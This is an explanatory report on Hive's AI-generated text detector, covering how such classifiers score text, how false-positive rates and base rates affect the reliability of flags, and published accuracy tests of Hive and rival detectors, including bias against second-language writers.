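# Hive's AI-generated text detector and the false-positive debate

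## What is Hive's text detector, and what does its score mean?

Hive, founded by Kevin Guo and Dmitriy Karpman, is a private San Francisco company that sells machine-learning models to other businesses. Much of its work is moderating what people post on social networks, chat sites and livestreams. It also sells detectors, which estimate whether a picture, a recording or a passage of writing came from a person or a generative model. Hive is better known for its image and video detectors than for its text detector.

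Text detectors are controversial mostly because of false positives, in which the software labels human writing as AI-generated. A teacher may then take the label as proof of cheating when the student wrote the essay unaided. Teachers, students and detector companies have argued over how common false positives are since schools began using these tools in response to ChatGPT.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 1 February 2023, Hive (2023) announced its text detector and put a free demo on its website. The announcement focused on schools. Some districts had already banned ChatGPT, and Hive offered teachers a counterpart to the plagiarism checker. OpenAI had released its own free detector the day before, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023). About six months later, OpenAI took it offline because of its "low rate of accuracy",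 as quoted by Times Higher Education, while Hive's detector stayed available. Hive reported at launch that its detector had wrongly flagged only 1% of the human writing in the company's own test of 242 passages.

### Where people can use it now

Hive offers text detection to businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send in a text and get a result back. Hive's *AI-Generated Content Detection* lists three separate detection APIs, one for images and video, one for text and one for audio. On its product page, *AI-Generated & Deepfake Content Detection*, the company markets the text version to teachers, platforms fighting spam, and recruiters who suspect that a chatbot wrote a cover letter. Hive's public price list, *Pricing*, has AI detection entries for images, audio and video but none for text. (The "Text Moderation" it lists at $0.50 per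 thousand requests is a trust-and-safety product, not a detector.) Hive promises enterprise customers access to all its models, so a buyer probably has to arrange text detection with the sales staff.

Everyone else can use a free Chrome extension. Tom's Guide explains in *This tool identifies AI-generated images, text and videos* that a reader can select text on a web page, right-click and choose Hive AI Detector, or paste the text into a box. The extension's Chrome store listing shows 50,000 users and a last update on 11 January 2025. At about 79 kilobytes, the extension is far too small to contain a modern text classifier, so the analysis almost certainly runs on Hive's servers, where the company can change the model without updating the extension. The update date is therefore weak evidence of the detector's age.

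Hive's newer products offer little or no text detection. In November 2025 the company launched a bot on the social network X. In *Introducing New Free X Bot To Analyze and Detect AI-Generated Content* (2025), Hive invited users to ask it about "a post, image, video, or audio clip". The rest of the announcement concerns media files and deepfakes, though "post" could include writing. Hive (2026) launched Hive Detect for Enterprises in January. It lets office staff check images, videos, music and speech by dragging files into a window, and the announcement doesn't mention text. Both announcements link to a free demo site, which Hive describes as a place to upload media files. The 2023 post still links to the original text demo, but the free text detector Hive now advertises is the extension.

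### How a trained classifier works

Hive's detector is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. To build one, engineers collect passages they know were written by people or by language models. The model converts each passage into numbers and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares the score with the correct label, 1 for AI and 0 for human, and adjusts the model's internal weights to bring later scores closer to the labels. The scores are close to arbitrary at first, but after enough rounds the weights encode the statistical differences between the two sets of text, including some that no engineer could put into words. They also encode differences that come only from how the passages were collected. If the human set held only school essays and the AI set only product descriptions, a model could classify nearly every passage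 correctly just by telling essays from product descriptions.

Other detectors measure how predictable the words are, and need labelled examples only to decide where to draw the line. The usual measure is perplexity, which Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes as roughly how surprising a sequence of words is to a particular language model. For a text of *n* words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

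where *p* is the probability that the language model gave to each word after processing the words before it. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10; at one in two, it is 2. Chatbots build sentences out of words that a language model rates as probable, so their prose tends to come out low. So does some human prose, Schnell points out, such as technical writing full of standard phrases.

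In 2023, GPTZero, an early rival of Hive's detector, used a text's average perplexity and its "burstiness", the variation in perplexity, according to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*. DetectGPT, a Stanford project from the same year, makes small changes to a passage and checks how far its probability falls. Stanford Engineering presented this as more robust than looking at the original text alone.

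The two methods make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, so any flag had to be a false positive. The test used a trained classifier, an open version of the commercial detector Pangram, and a predictability measure called Binoculars. The two flagged 5,278 pages in common. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about 5,422. A page that one detector wrongly flagged was therefore no more likely than any other page to be flagged by the second. This matters for judging Hive because much of the early criticism of detectors concerned predictability measures. Findings about which writers those measures wrongly flag don't automatically apply to a trained classifier, whose errors depend on its training data.

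Hive discloses little about its training data. Hive's *Text Detection* describes "a vast dataset" of human and artificial writing from many genres, "with a focus on essays and school assignments". That focus suits a tool for teachers and gives some reason to expect better results on essays than on, say, legal contracts. Hive's documentation doesn't give the number of texts, the date of the last retraining, or the type of model, and doesn't mention whether the model uses predictability as an input. Hive lists ChatGPT, GPT-3 and "other popular engines" as sources of text that the detector can catch, but doesn't name the others. In the Chrome store, the company mentions millions of training examples, but that figure covers images, video and audio as well as text. Hive's image detector is better documented, because it has a public model card (a sort of technical data sheet), NVIDIA's *ai-generated-image-detection*.

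The missing detail that matters most in practice may be which languages the detector supports. Hive's product page lists "broad language support" for audio and music, but not for text. Detectors can fail badly in languages they weren't trained on. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one widely downloaded detector, trained on English, flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and generally gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. Hive's detector wasn't part of that test, but a teacher with essays in Kazakh or Polish has no published basis for trusting Hive's scores.

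### From an essay to a verdict

According to Hive's API reference, the detector splits the text into chunks of 2,048 characters and labels each chunk AI-generated or human-written. For each chunk, it also returns a confidence score from 0.0 to 1.0 and the chunk's start and end positions. The whole text gets its own label and confidence score.

A 900-word essay has about 5,400 characters, at roughly six characters a word including spaces. The first two chunks hold 2,048 characters each, or about 340 words, and the third holds the remaining 1,304, or just under 220 words. If their "AI-generated" scores were 0.08, 0.97 and 0.35 (invented numbers, but a plausible mixed result), the first and third chunks would look human-written and the second would look like a chatbot's work.

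The verdict on the whole essay could depend on how the software combines the chunk scores. If it averages them by length, the overall score is 0.48, which is just on the human side of a 0.5 cutoff. A majority vote also gives "human-written". If the software uses the highest chunk score, the result is 0.97, and the essay is classified as AI-generated. Hive's API reference doesn't explain which of these rules applies, if any. Elsewhere, the company says it calculates a classification for the text "in its entirety" and also splits it into chunks. This suggests a separate calculation on the whole text, in which case the overall score need not follow from the chunk scores. A teacher who sees a mixed result has to look at both the overall score and the chunk scores, and can't work out one from the other.

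Chunking also makes the results less precise, because the detector splits text by character count rather than at paragraph breaks. If the student had pasted in a chatbot's text from character 1,500 to character 3,000, it would make up 27% of the first chunk and 46% of the second, so neither chunk would be mostly AI. A flag applies to a whole chunk, about a page of double-spaced text, and can't identify a particular sentence.

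Even the chunk size is uncertain, because another version of Hive's product page gives 1,024 characters, half the figure in the documentation. At that size the same essay yields six chunks, and the last has only 280 characters, or fewer than 50 words, which is little text to judge by. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes a separate cut-off for each range of lengths, and has the detector return "insufficient evidence at this length" wherever it would catch too little AI text. Hive's reference describes only two possible labels for a chunk and no equivalent of "insufficient evidence."

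### What the number means

In the Chrome store, Hive describes the result as the "likelihood" that something is AI-generated, which may lead a teacher to read 0.98 as a 98% chance that the student cheated. Schnell warns against reading any detector's percentage this way, because the number may be a model score rescaled to look like a probability. Rival products also use similar numbers for different quantities. Pangram's 50% means that half of the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, while Hive's 0.5 means that the text's score falls midway between the two classes.

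To judge a detector one has to count its right and wrong verdicts on texts of known origin. Schnell imagines a detector that gets 95% of AI texts right and 95% of human texts right, and 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-generated:

| | Detector labels it AI-generated | Detector labels it human-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated essays (100) | 95, correct | 5, false negatives |
| Human-written essays (9,900) | 495, false positives | 9,405, correct |

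Each row gives an error rate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines the false positive rate as the proportion of human-written text that the detector wrongly classifies as AI-generated. Here that is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the proportion of AI-generated text that it wrongly classifies as human-written, here 5 out of 100, also 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of human text and the percentage of AI text classified correctly, here 95%. It is a fairer measure than plain accuracy when one class is rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these essays, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

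A teacher holding a flagged essay needs the first column instead. The detector flagged 590 essays, and only 95 of them were AI-generated. That share, 16%, is the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, the share of all the checked texts that really are AI-generated. With base rate *b*, false negative rate *m* and false positive rate *f*,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

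If the base rate rises to 10%, the same detector's flags are correct 68% of the time, and at 50%, Schnell's other case, they are correct 95% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a confidence score. Suppose, generously, that a score of 0.98 meant exactly a 98% chance that a text was AI-written, in a collection half human and half AI. In a class where one essay in a hundred came from a chatbot, an essay with that score would have about a 33% chance of being AI-written. Hive doesn't publish the mix of texts behind its scores, so nobody outside the company can make that correction for a real class.

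A longer text is split into more chunks, which gives the detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written chunks and its errors were independent, a human-written essay of three chunks would have about a 3% chance of at least one false flag, and an essay of six chunks nearly 6%. Errors within one student's essay probably cluster, which would lower those figures.

A detector labels a text as AI-generated when its score passes a cut-off called the threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer human texts are wrongly flagged, but more AI-generated texts get through. Lowering it does the reverse. The same threshold can also produce very different false-positive rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a comparison from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors, in which GLTR, an early tool based on how predictable a text is, flagged 99.3% of human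 texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Between 0.5 and 0.95, the rate for a classifier trained to spot ChatGPT's output fell only from 15.8% to 10.4%, while Binoculars, another detector, wrongly flagged almost no human texts at any threshold. A score of 0.9 therefore means little until someone has measured how many human texts score that high on the same detector.

*IdeaLens* (2026) describes how to measure that. It scored 80,000 documents known to be human-written and set its detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. The paper cautions that a threshold set on one kind of writing may have a different error rate on another, and it accepts a threshold only if the sample is large enough to expect at least 25 false positives. Hive's documentation gives neither the threshold behind its labels nor the false positive rate at different scores. API customers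 receive the raw score and could set their own threshold, but by the *IdeaLens* standard, a school aiming for a 1% false positive rate would first need 2,500 essays it knew its students had written themselves.

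## How accurate has Hive's detector proved in tests?

Only three published tests seem to give results for Hive's text detector. Hive ran the first itself in early 2023, and university researchers in England and South Africa ran the other two about a year later. The detector placed near the top in all three, but its false positive rate was 1% in Hive's own test and 13% in the one from England.

### Hive's launch test

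Hive put together 242 passages, some by ChatGPT and some by people, in styles from casual to technical and academic. It made a point of including people learning English as a second language, because a detector might mistake their phrasing for a machine's. It then compared its detector with GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier and a detector from Writer, a company that sells AI writing software. Because balanced accuracy averages the results on human and AI text, the last column follows from the other two:

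| Detector | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | AI passages caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 99% | 1% | about 99% |
| GPTZero | 83% | 30% | about 96% |
| OpenAI | 73% | 12.5% | about 59% |
| Writer | not given | 46% | unknown |

GPTZero caught nearly as much AI text as Hive did, and did worse overall almost entirely because it flagged so many human writers. OpenAI's classifier had fewer false positives than GPTZero but missed about 40% of AI passages.

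Hive didn't publish how many of the 242 passages were human. All four false positive rates fit a total of 120, with 1, 15, 36 and 55 passages wrongly flagged, but they also fit some other totals. If 120 is right, Hive's 1% is a single passage, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) runs from 0.1% to 4.6%. Luck is very unlikely to produce 1 error against 15, so the result would show that Hive's detector beat its rivals on these passages, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 4% one.

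The other weakness, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that Hive chose the passages used to test its own product. It hasn't released them or said whether it kept them separate from its training collections. If both came from the same sources, Hive's classifier had an advantage over the other three. Hive also doesn't say whether it set its threshold before or after seeing the scores. And a company can choose not to publish a test that goes badly.

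The evidence for learners of English is especially weak because Hive gave no separate figure for them. If they wrote, say, 20 of the passages (an invented number) and Hive's detector got every one right, its actual false positive rate for such writers could still be as high as 16%.

Hive cites outside support from Mark Hachman, a PCWorld journalist who tried its detector after OpenAI released its own. Hive says Hachman recommended its detector to readers disappointed by OpenAI's tool, and praised its accuracy and clear confidence scores. Hive calls his testing informal and reports no counts from it, so it provides no error rate.

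### OpenAI's classifier as a yardstick

OpenAI's classifier was easy to outperform. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with those rates would flag 26 of them and 81 human-written essays, so only about one flag in four would be correct.

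OpenAI's figure of 26% is less than half the 59% that Hive's figures imply for the same classifier. Hive's AI passages were probably easier to spot than OpenAI's, but Hive may also have counted weaker verdicts as detections. OpenAI counted only texts that its tool labelled "likely AI-written", and it had set the threshold to keep false positives low. If Hive's passages were easy, the 99% it reported for its own detector would probably also drop on a harder set.

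OpenAI also listed its tool's weaknesses. The tool was very unreliable on text shorter than 1,000 characters, and it sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with great confidence. OpenAI explained that classifiers built on neural networks tend to be badly calibrated on text unlike their training data, and can be extremely confident when they are wrong. Hive's detector is presumably susceptible to the same problem, so a high confidence score from it doesn't rule out a mistake.

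OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023. Times Higher Education quoted Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, who concluded that if the company that built the chatbots had given up, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". The next test of Hive's detector suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least about text that students copy straight from a chatbot.

### The Durham physics essays

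For *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024) used a real take-home assignment from Durham University's Physics in Society course. Students have 48 hours to write up to 300 words on each of five questions, such as whether Kuhn or Popper describes physics more accurately.

The researchers assembled 60 submissions of five essays each. Students had handed in 30 of them before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 wrote the other 30 in response to reworded versions of the same questions, with suggestions from the syllabus to make the answers more varied. Essays in both groups averaged about 285 words, so length gave nothing away. The team ran everything through five detectors and reduced the results to a yes or no for each submission:

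| Detector | AI submissions caught (of 30) | Human submissions wrongly flagged (of 30) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 29 | 0 | 98% |
| Hive | 30 | 4 | 93% |
| Radar | 25 | 2 | 88% |
| QuillBot | 30 | 10 | 83% |
| Sapling | 30 | 18 | 70% |

(ZeroGPT is a different product from GPTZero, and Radar is an open-source research tool.)

Hive wrongly flagged four of the 30 human submissions, a false-positive rate of 13% with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 30%. That interval is probably a little too narrow, because only 20 students wrote the 30 submissions, and a detector that misclassifies one piece by a student may well misclassify another in the same style.

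The gap between 13% and the 1% in Hive's own test is hard to attribute to chance. If the true rate were 1% and the errors were independent, four or more false flags in 30 would occur about once in 4,500 tries, or about once in 20 if the rate were 4.6%, the top of the interval for Hive's own test. Some authors wrote more than one essay, which makes several false flags together somewhat less surprising. But it is more likely that the Durham essays were harder for the detector than the passages Hive had picked, or that Hive changed the model or its threshold between the tests.

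Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some of the four flagged students used a language model, because GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT, had been available since 2019. But GPT-2 wrote far worse than GPT-4, and ZeroGPT flagged none of the 30 human submissions, so the four flags were almost certainly mistakes.

ZeroGPT's lead over Hive is less secure than the table suggests. Hive produced four false positives and ZeroGPT none, but if both were equally prone to such errors, all four would be Hive's one time in 16. Hive's lead over Sapling, which produced 18, is much too large to be luck.

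The study also had five markers who had worked on the course grade the submissions without knowing who wrote them, then guess which were AI-generated. They were right between 57% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to suspect essays with em dashes or numbered points. Hive's detector was right 93% of the time on the same submissions, so despite its false positives, it was much more accurate than experienced markers working from the prose alone.

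Hive's detector caught all 30 AI essays, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. The essays were also GPT-4 output that no student had edited or mixed with their own sentences. The researchers tried several paraphrasing tools and noticed little effect on detection, but they published no counts for these tests and suspected that the tools might have been poor.

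Results from physics essays may not carry over to other subjects. In *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on commentaries about Old English poetry, 28 by Oxford students and 40 by GPT-4. ZeroGPT, the best detector in the physics study, caught only 16 of the 40, and its accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%. QuillBot improved. It had wrongly flagged a third of the physics students, but it flagged none of the Oxford students and caught 37 of the 40 AI commentaries. The Oxford test didn't include Hive, but since the other two detectors' results changed so much between assignments, Hive's 13% can't be taken as its rate for history essays or lab reports.

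### Forty essays from South Africa

The third test contained no AI text, so it measured only false positives. Chaka (2024), in *Accuracy pecking order*, collected 40 essays that students had submitted to the English department of a South African distance-learning university between 2018 and 2022. Half were by native English speakers and half by students with another home language, and the essays averaged about 440 words. In January and February 2024, Chaka ran them through 30 detectors that anyone could use for free.

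Copyleaks and Undetectable AI flagged none of the 40 essays. Hive's detector tied for second place with one from Scribbr. Nine detectors flagged all 40, so they were no more useful than a program that always answers "AI".

Chaka doesn't give Hive's number of errors in the text, but the ranking narrows it down. Hive made at least one, or it would have shared first place. ZeroGPT came fifth with nine, so if each place stands for a different number of errors, Hive made at most six. That would put its false positive rate between 2.5% and 15%. Durham's 13% is within that range and Hive's own 1% is just below it, but with a sample of 40, the result is compatible with both.

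Chaka also applied a harsh standard, which may inflate the figure. An essay that ZeroGPT rated 6.88% AI counted as a false positive, because Chaka argues that any AI percentage on an honest essay harms the student. Most teachers would ignore a score of 7%. Some of the errors attributed to Hive may have been similarly low scores, which its detector would have labelled human-written.

Chaka found that none of the 30 detectors consistently flagged learners of English more often than native speakers. This is the only outside evidence on how Hive's detector handles learners' writing, and it comes from 20 essays by university students taking English as a major subject. These students probably write more fluently than people in their first year of learning the language.

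### How old the results are

All three tests are nearly three years old or older. Hive's used the original ChatGPT, and Durham's used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. No later results for Hive's text detector have turned up, and the larger recent comparisons of rival detectors leave it out. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* evaluates 13 mainstream detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and code. It may include Hive's, but this is unconfirmed.

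A detector can become worse at catching AI text each time a new chatbot with a different style comes out, unless the company retrains it. A new chatbot doesn't directly change the false positive rate, which concerns only human writing, but retraining can. A classifier trained to recognise new kinds of AI prose may become more or less likely to flag some human writers. Hive said at launch that it was continuously improving its model, so today's false positive rate could be higher or lower than Durham's. Nobody outside the company has published a measurement of the current rate.

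### How many flags would be right?

For a school, the difference between a 1% and a 13.3% false positive rate is enormous. Take 1,000 essays, of which either 100 or 20 are AI-written, and assume that Hive's detector catches every one of those, as it did at Durham:

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | Innocent writers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (Hive's test) | 9 | 92% |
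| 100 | 13.3% (Durham) | 120 | 45% |
| 20 | 1% (Hive's test) | 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 13.3% (Durham) | 131 | 13% |

If 100 essays were AI-written, a teacher who trusted every flag would catch all 100 but also accuse nine innocent students, based on Hive's false-positive rate. At Durham's rate, most of the accused students would be innocent, and if only 20 essays were AI-written, about seven in eight flags would be wrong.

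The Durham rate is uncertain. With 100 AI-written essays, 69% of flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 5%, and 27% at a rate of 30%. At launch, Hive advised teachers to use the detector for screening, as one part of a broader investigation and never as the sole basis for a decision. At most rates in the Durham range, a teacher who relied on the detector alone would wrongly accuse a large share of the students it flagged.

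## How well do rival detectors perform, and what limits them all?

In recent tests, the best commercial detectors flagged almost no human writing and caught nearly everything a chatbot wrote from a simple request. They did much worse when AI had rewritten or polished a person's text. The two broadest comparisons, from the University of Chicago and the research group Epoch AI, left out Hive, so their results can't be used to estimate Hive's error rates.

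### The Chicago test

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and Amazon and restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from 80 words for Amazon reviews to 967 for novel excerpts, with news articles at 460. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, at about the same length. The researchers then tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, on both the human and AI passages.

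A score of 0.5 means something different on each detector, so Jabarian and Imas also compared them at a fixed false positive rate, which they call a policy cap. A school first decides how many false flags it can tolerate, say 1 in 200 human texts. It then sets each detector's threshold to the level that produces no more than that, and counts how much AI text the detector still catches. The ranges below cover the four language models:

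| Detector | Human text flagged at 0.5 | AI text missed at 0.5 | AI text missed, 1% cap | AI text missed, 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.4–14% | 0.8–23% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa seems to catch nearly all AI text, but only because it flags nearly everything. When its false positive rate is capped at 1%, it catches almost nothing. GPTZero's 100% miss rate has a different cause. It wrongly flagged about 14 human passages and scored them as high as AI text, so no threshold could separate the two, and it could get its false positive rate below 0.7% only by flagging nothing. Pangram missed less AI text under the caps than at 0.5 because its false positive rate at 0.5 was below the caps, which allowed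 a lower threshold.

Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to count the misses, so the capped results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy slightly. Pangram's measured false positive rate was zero, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.2%. A bigger problem for schools is that the collection contains no student essays.

### Epoch AI's test of newer versions

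Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 authors and split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt and another 297 imitating a particular author's style.

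| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, basic prompt | AI text missed, style imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses. If it had counted them as detections, the miss rates for imitated text would have been 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. All three detectors did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of them.

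The two false positive rates of zero are less precise than they look, because each author contributed five of the 495 human passages. If the passages were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. If a detector tends to treat an author's passages alike, the effective sample size is closer to 99 than to 495, and the upper limit is nearly 4%.

In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged a tenth of the fiction, which accounted for 16 of its 19 false positives. But in the Chicago test, where half the human passages came from novels, it wrongly flagged about one passage in 1,000. The gap could be due to the choice of fiction, since the Chicago novels were older books and Epoch AI drew on published short-story writers, or to the different versions of the detector tested.

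### What a new chatbot does to an old detector

Epoch AI tested Pangram version 3.3.2. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested the same version on a harder task, in which 23 language models rewrote scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 original abstracts. But the share of rewrites that it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. Pangram retired the version on 30 September 2026, so its successor may do better.

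Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own classifiers and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A classifier trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. Outdated training data didn't explain all the failures. A classifier trained on all of a vendor's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but it caught far fewer at one or two releases where the vocabulary changed sharply.

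Hive's detection rates for the original ChatGPT and GPT-4 may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects newer models. But these experiments used small classifiers and one kind of text, so the performance of a commercial detector with broader training might decline less.

Keeping up with new models can also make detectors flag more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers, one per model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly every AI rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each classifier alone flagged about 1%. A single classifier trained on all 23 models kept false positives at 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

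### Turnitin's promise

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already use, says that to limit false accusations it doesn't report AI scores below 20% and tests its detector to keep false positives under 1%.

Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, ran 81 essays through Turnitin. Some were wholly human, some wholly AI-generated and some mixed. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays but did badly at estimating how much of a mixed essay was AI-generated. Its score was often too high when the true share was between 15% and 40%, and consistently too low when the share was between 70% and 100%.

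The result is consistent with Turnitin's claim, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Even if all 81 essays had been human-written and none had been flagged, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 human-written essays with no false flags.

Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that essays with more AI text do get higher scores, and that real submissions might give different results from a small set of artificial mixtures. He said the company accepts missing some AI text in order to minimise unfounded accusations, and that a detection should start a conversation between teacher and student. This is a reasonable defence of flagging an essay, but a weaker one of the percentage score, because a teacher could easily use the score to decide whether a student had a little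 help or a lot.

### Short texts

Jabarian and Imas looked separately at texts under 50 words. GPTZero missed 20% of Gemini-written restaurant reviews at that length, compared with 7% of those at all lengths. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the very short human reviews, and Pangram about 2%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages, which is arguably the better response.

Detectors miss much more AI text when people use rewriting tools to disguise it. After one such tool rewrote the Chicago passages, GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of them, depending on the genre and model. Originality.ai missed up to 21%, and Pangram missed no more than 5%.

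### Human text that AI has polished

If a student writes an essay, asks a chatbot to tidy the language, and a detector flags the result, whether the flag is a false positive depends on what the school prohibits. But the label "AI-generated" would be inaccurate, because the student wrote the essay.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed et al., 2025) tested detectors on Arabic articles before and after light AI polishing. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8 of 100 untouched articles as AI-generated. It flagged 88 after the language models Mistral or Gemma-3 polished them under an instruction to change 10%, but only 10 when Claude Sonnet 4 did the polishing.

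But the models didn't follow the instruction equally well. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured the overlap in vocabulary between each original and its polished version. If the models only swapped one word for another, the overlaps imply that Claude replaced about 6% of the distinct words, Mistral 21% and Gemma-3 38%. The researchers say Gemma-3's changes weren't minor. So the 88% is for moderate rewriting, and the result for truly light polishing is probably closer to Claude's.

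English results also depend on the detector and the amount of editing. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to check only the spelling and punctuation of 30 article introductions. ZeroGPT's average score rose from 6.5% to 20.2%, while Grammarly's rose from 1.6% to 3.0%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates for lightly edited research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither flagged any of the unedited originals. A detector with a false positive rate near zero on unedited writing can therefore still flag most writing that a chatbot has lightly edited.

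### Writers working in a second language

The most famous evidence of bias comes from Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who in 2023 ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had low perplexity, which suggested that the detectors were misclassifying prose as machine-written when a limited vocabulary made it predictable.

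The 61.3% figure is now mainly of historical interest. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same essays through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, which wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The error rate is much lower, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else about the essays must have triggered the flags. The researchers found no systematic bias in Czech, where Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by learners and 1% of those by native schoolchildren.

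The best evidence against a general bias comes from real applications to an American master's programme. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran essays from six admissions cycles through GPTZero, counting only its high-confidence verdicts. It flagged virtually none from the three cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. The sample is much larger than Stanford's, and the test is closer to how institutions use detectors. But applicants to a competitive graduate programme write better English than many learners, and have probably revised their essays more carefully than someone sitting an exam.

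Text length may explain part of the disagreement. After the Stanford study, Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

The choice of detector matters even more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free research detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing company's archive. False positive rates on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest predictability measures. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, which partly explains the extremes. Professional human editing lowered one classifier's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability measure, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had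 no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether the products schools buy are biased.

AI polishing may now put these writers at greater risk of being flagged than their unaided English does. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, found that GPTZero flagged none of 72 original research abstracts, half of them by authors in countries where English isn't widely spoken. After chatbots had improved the abstracts' readability, GPTZero labelled 18 of 72 polished versions (25%) from those authors as entirely AI-generated, against 8 of 72 (11%) from authors in English-speaking countries. These counts are small, but even a detector that treated everyone's polished text alike would flag people writing in a second language more often, because they have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

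### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*  (2023) that the overlap between human and AI writing limits every possible detector. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their bound is

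$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}.$$

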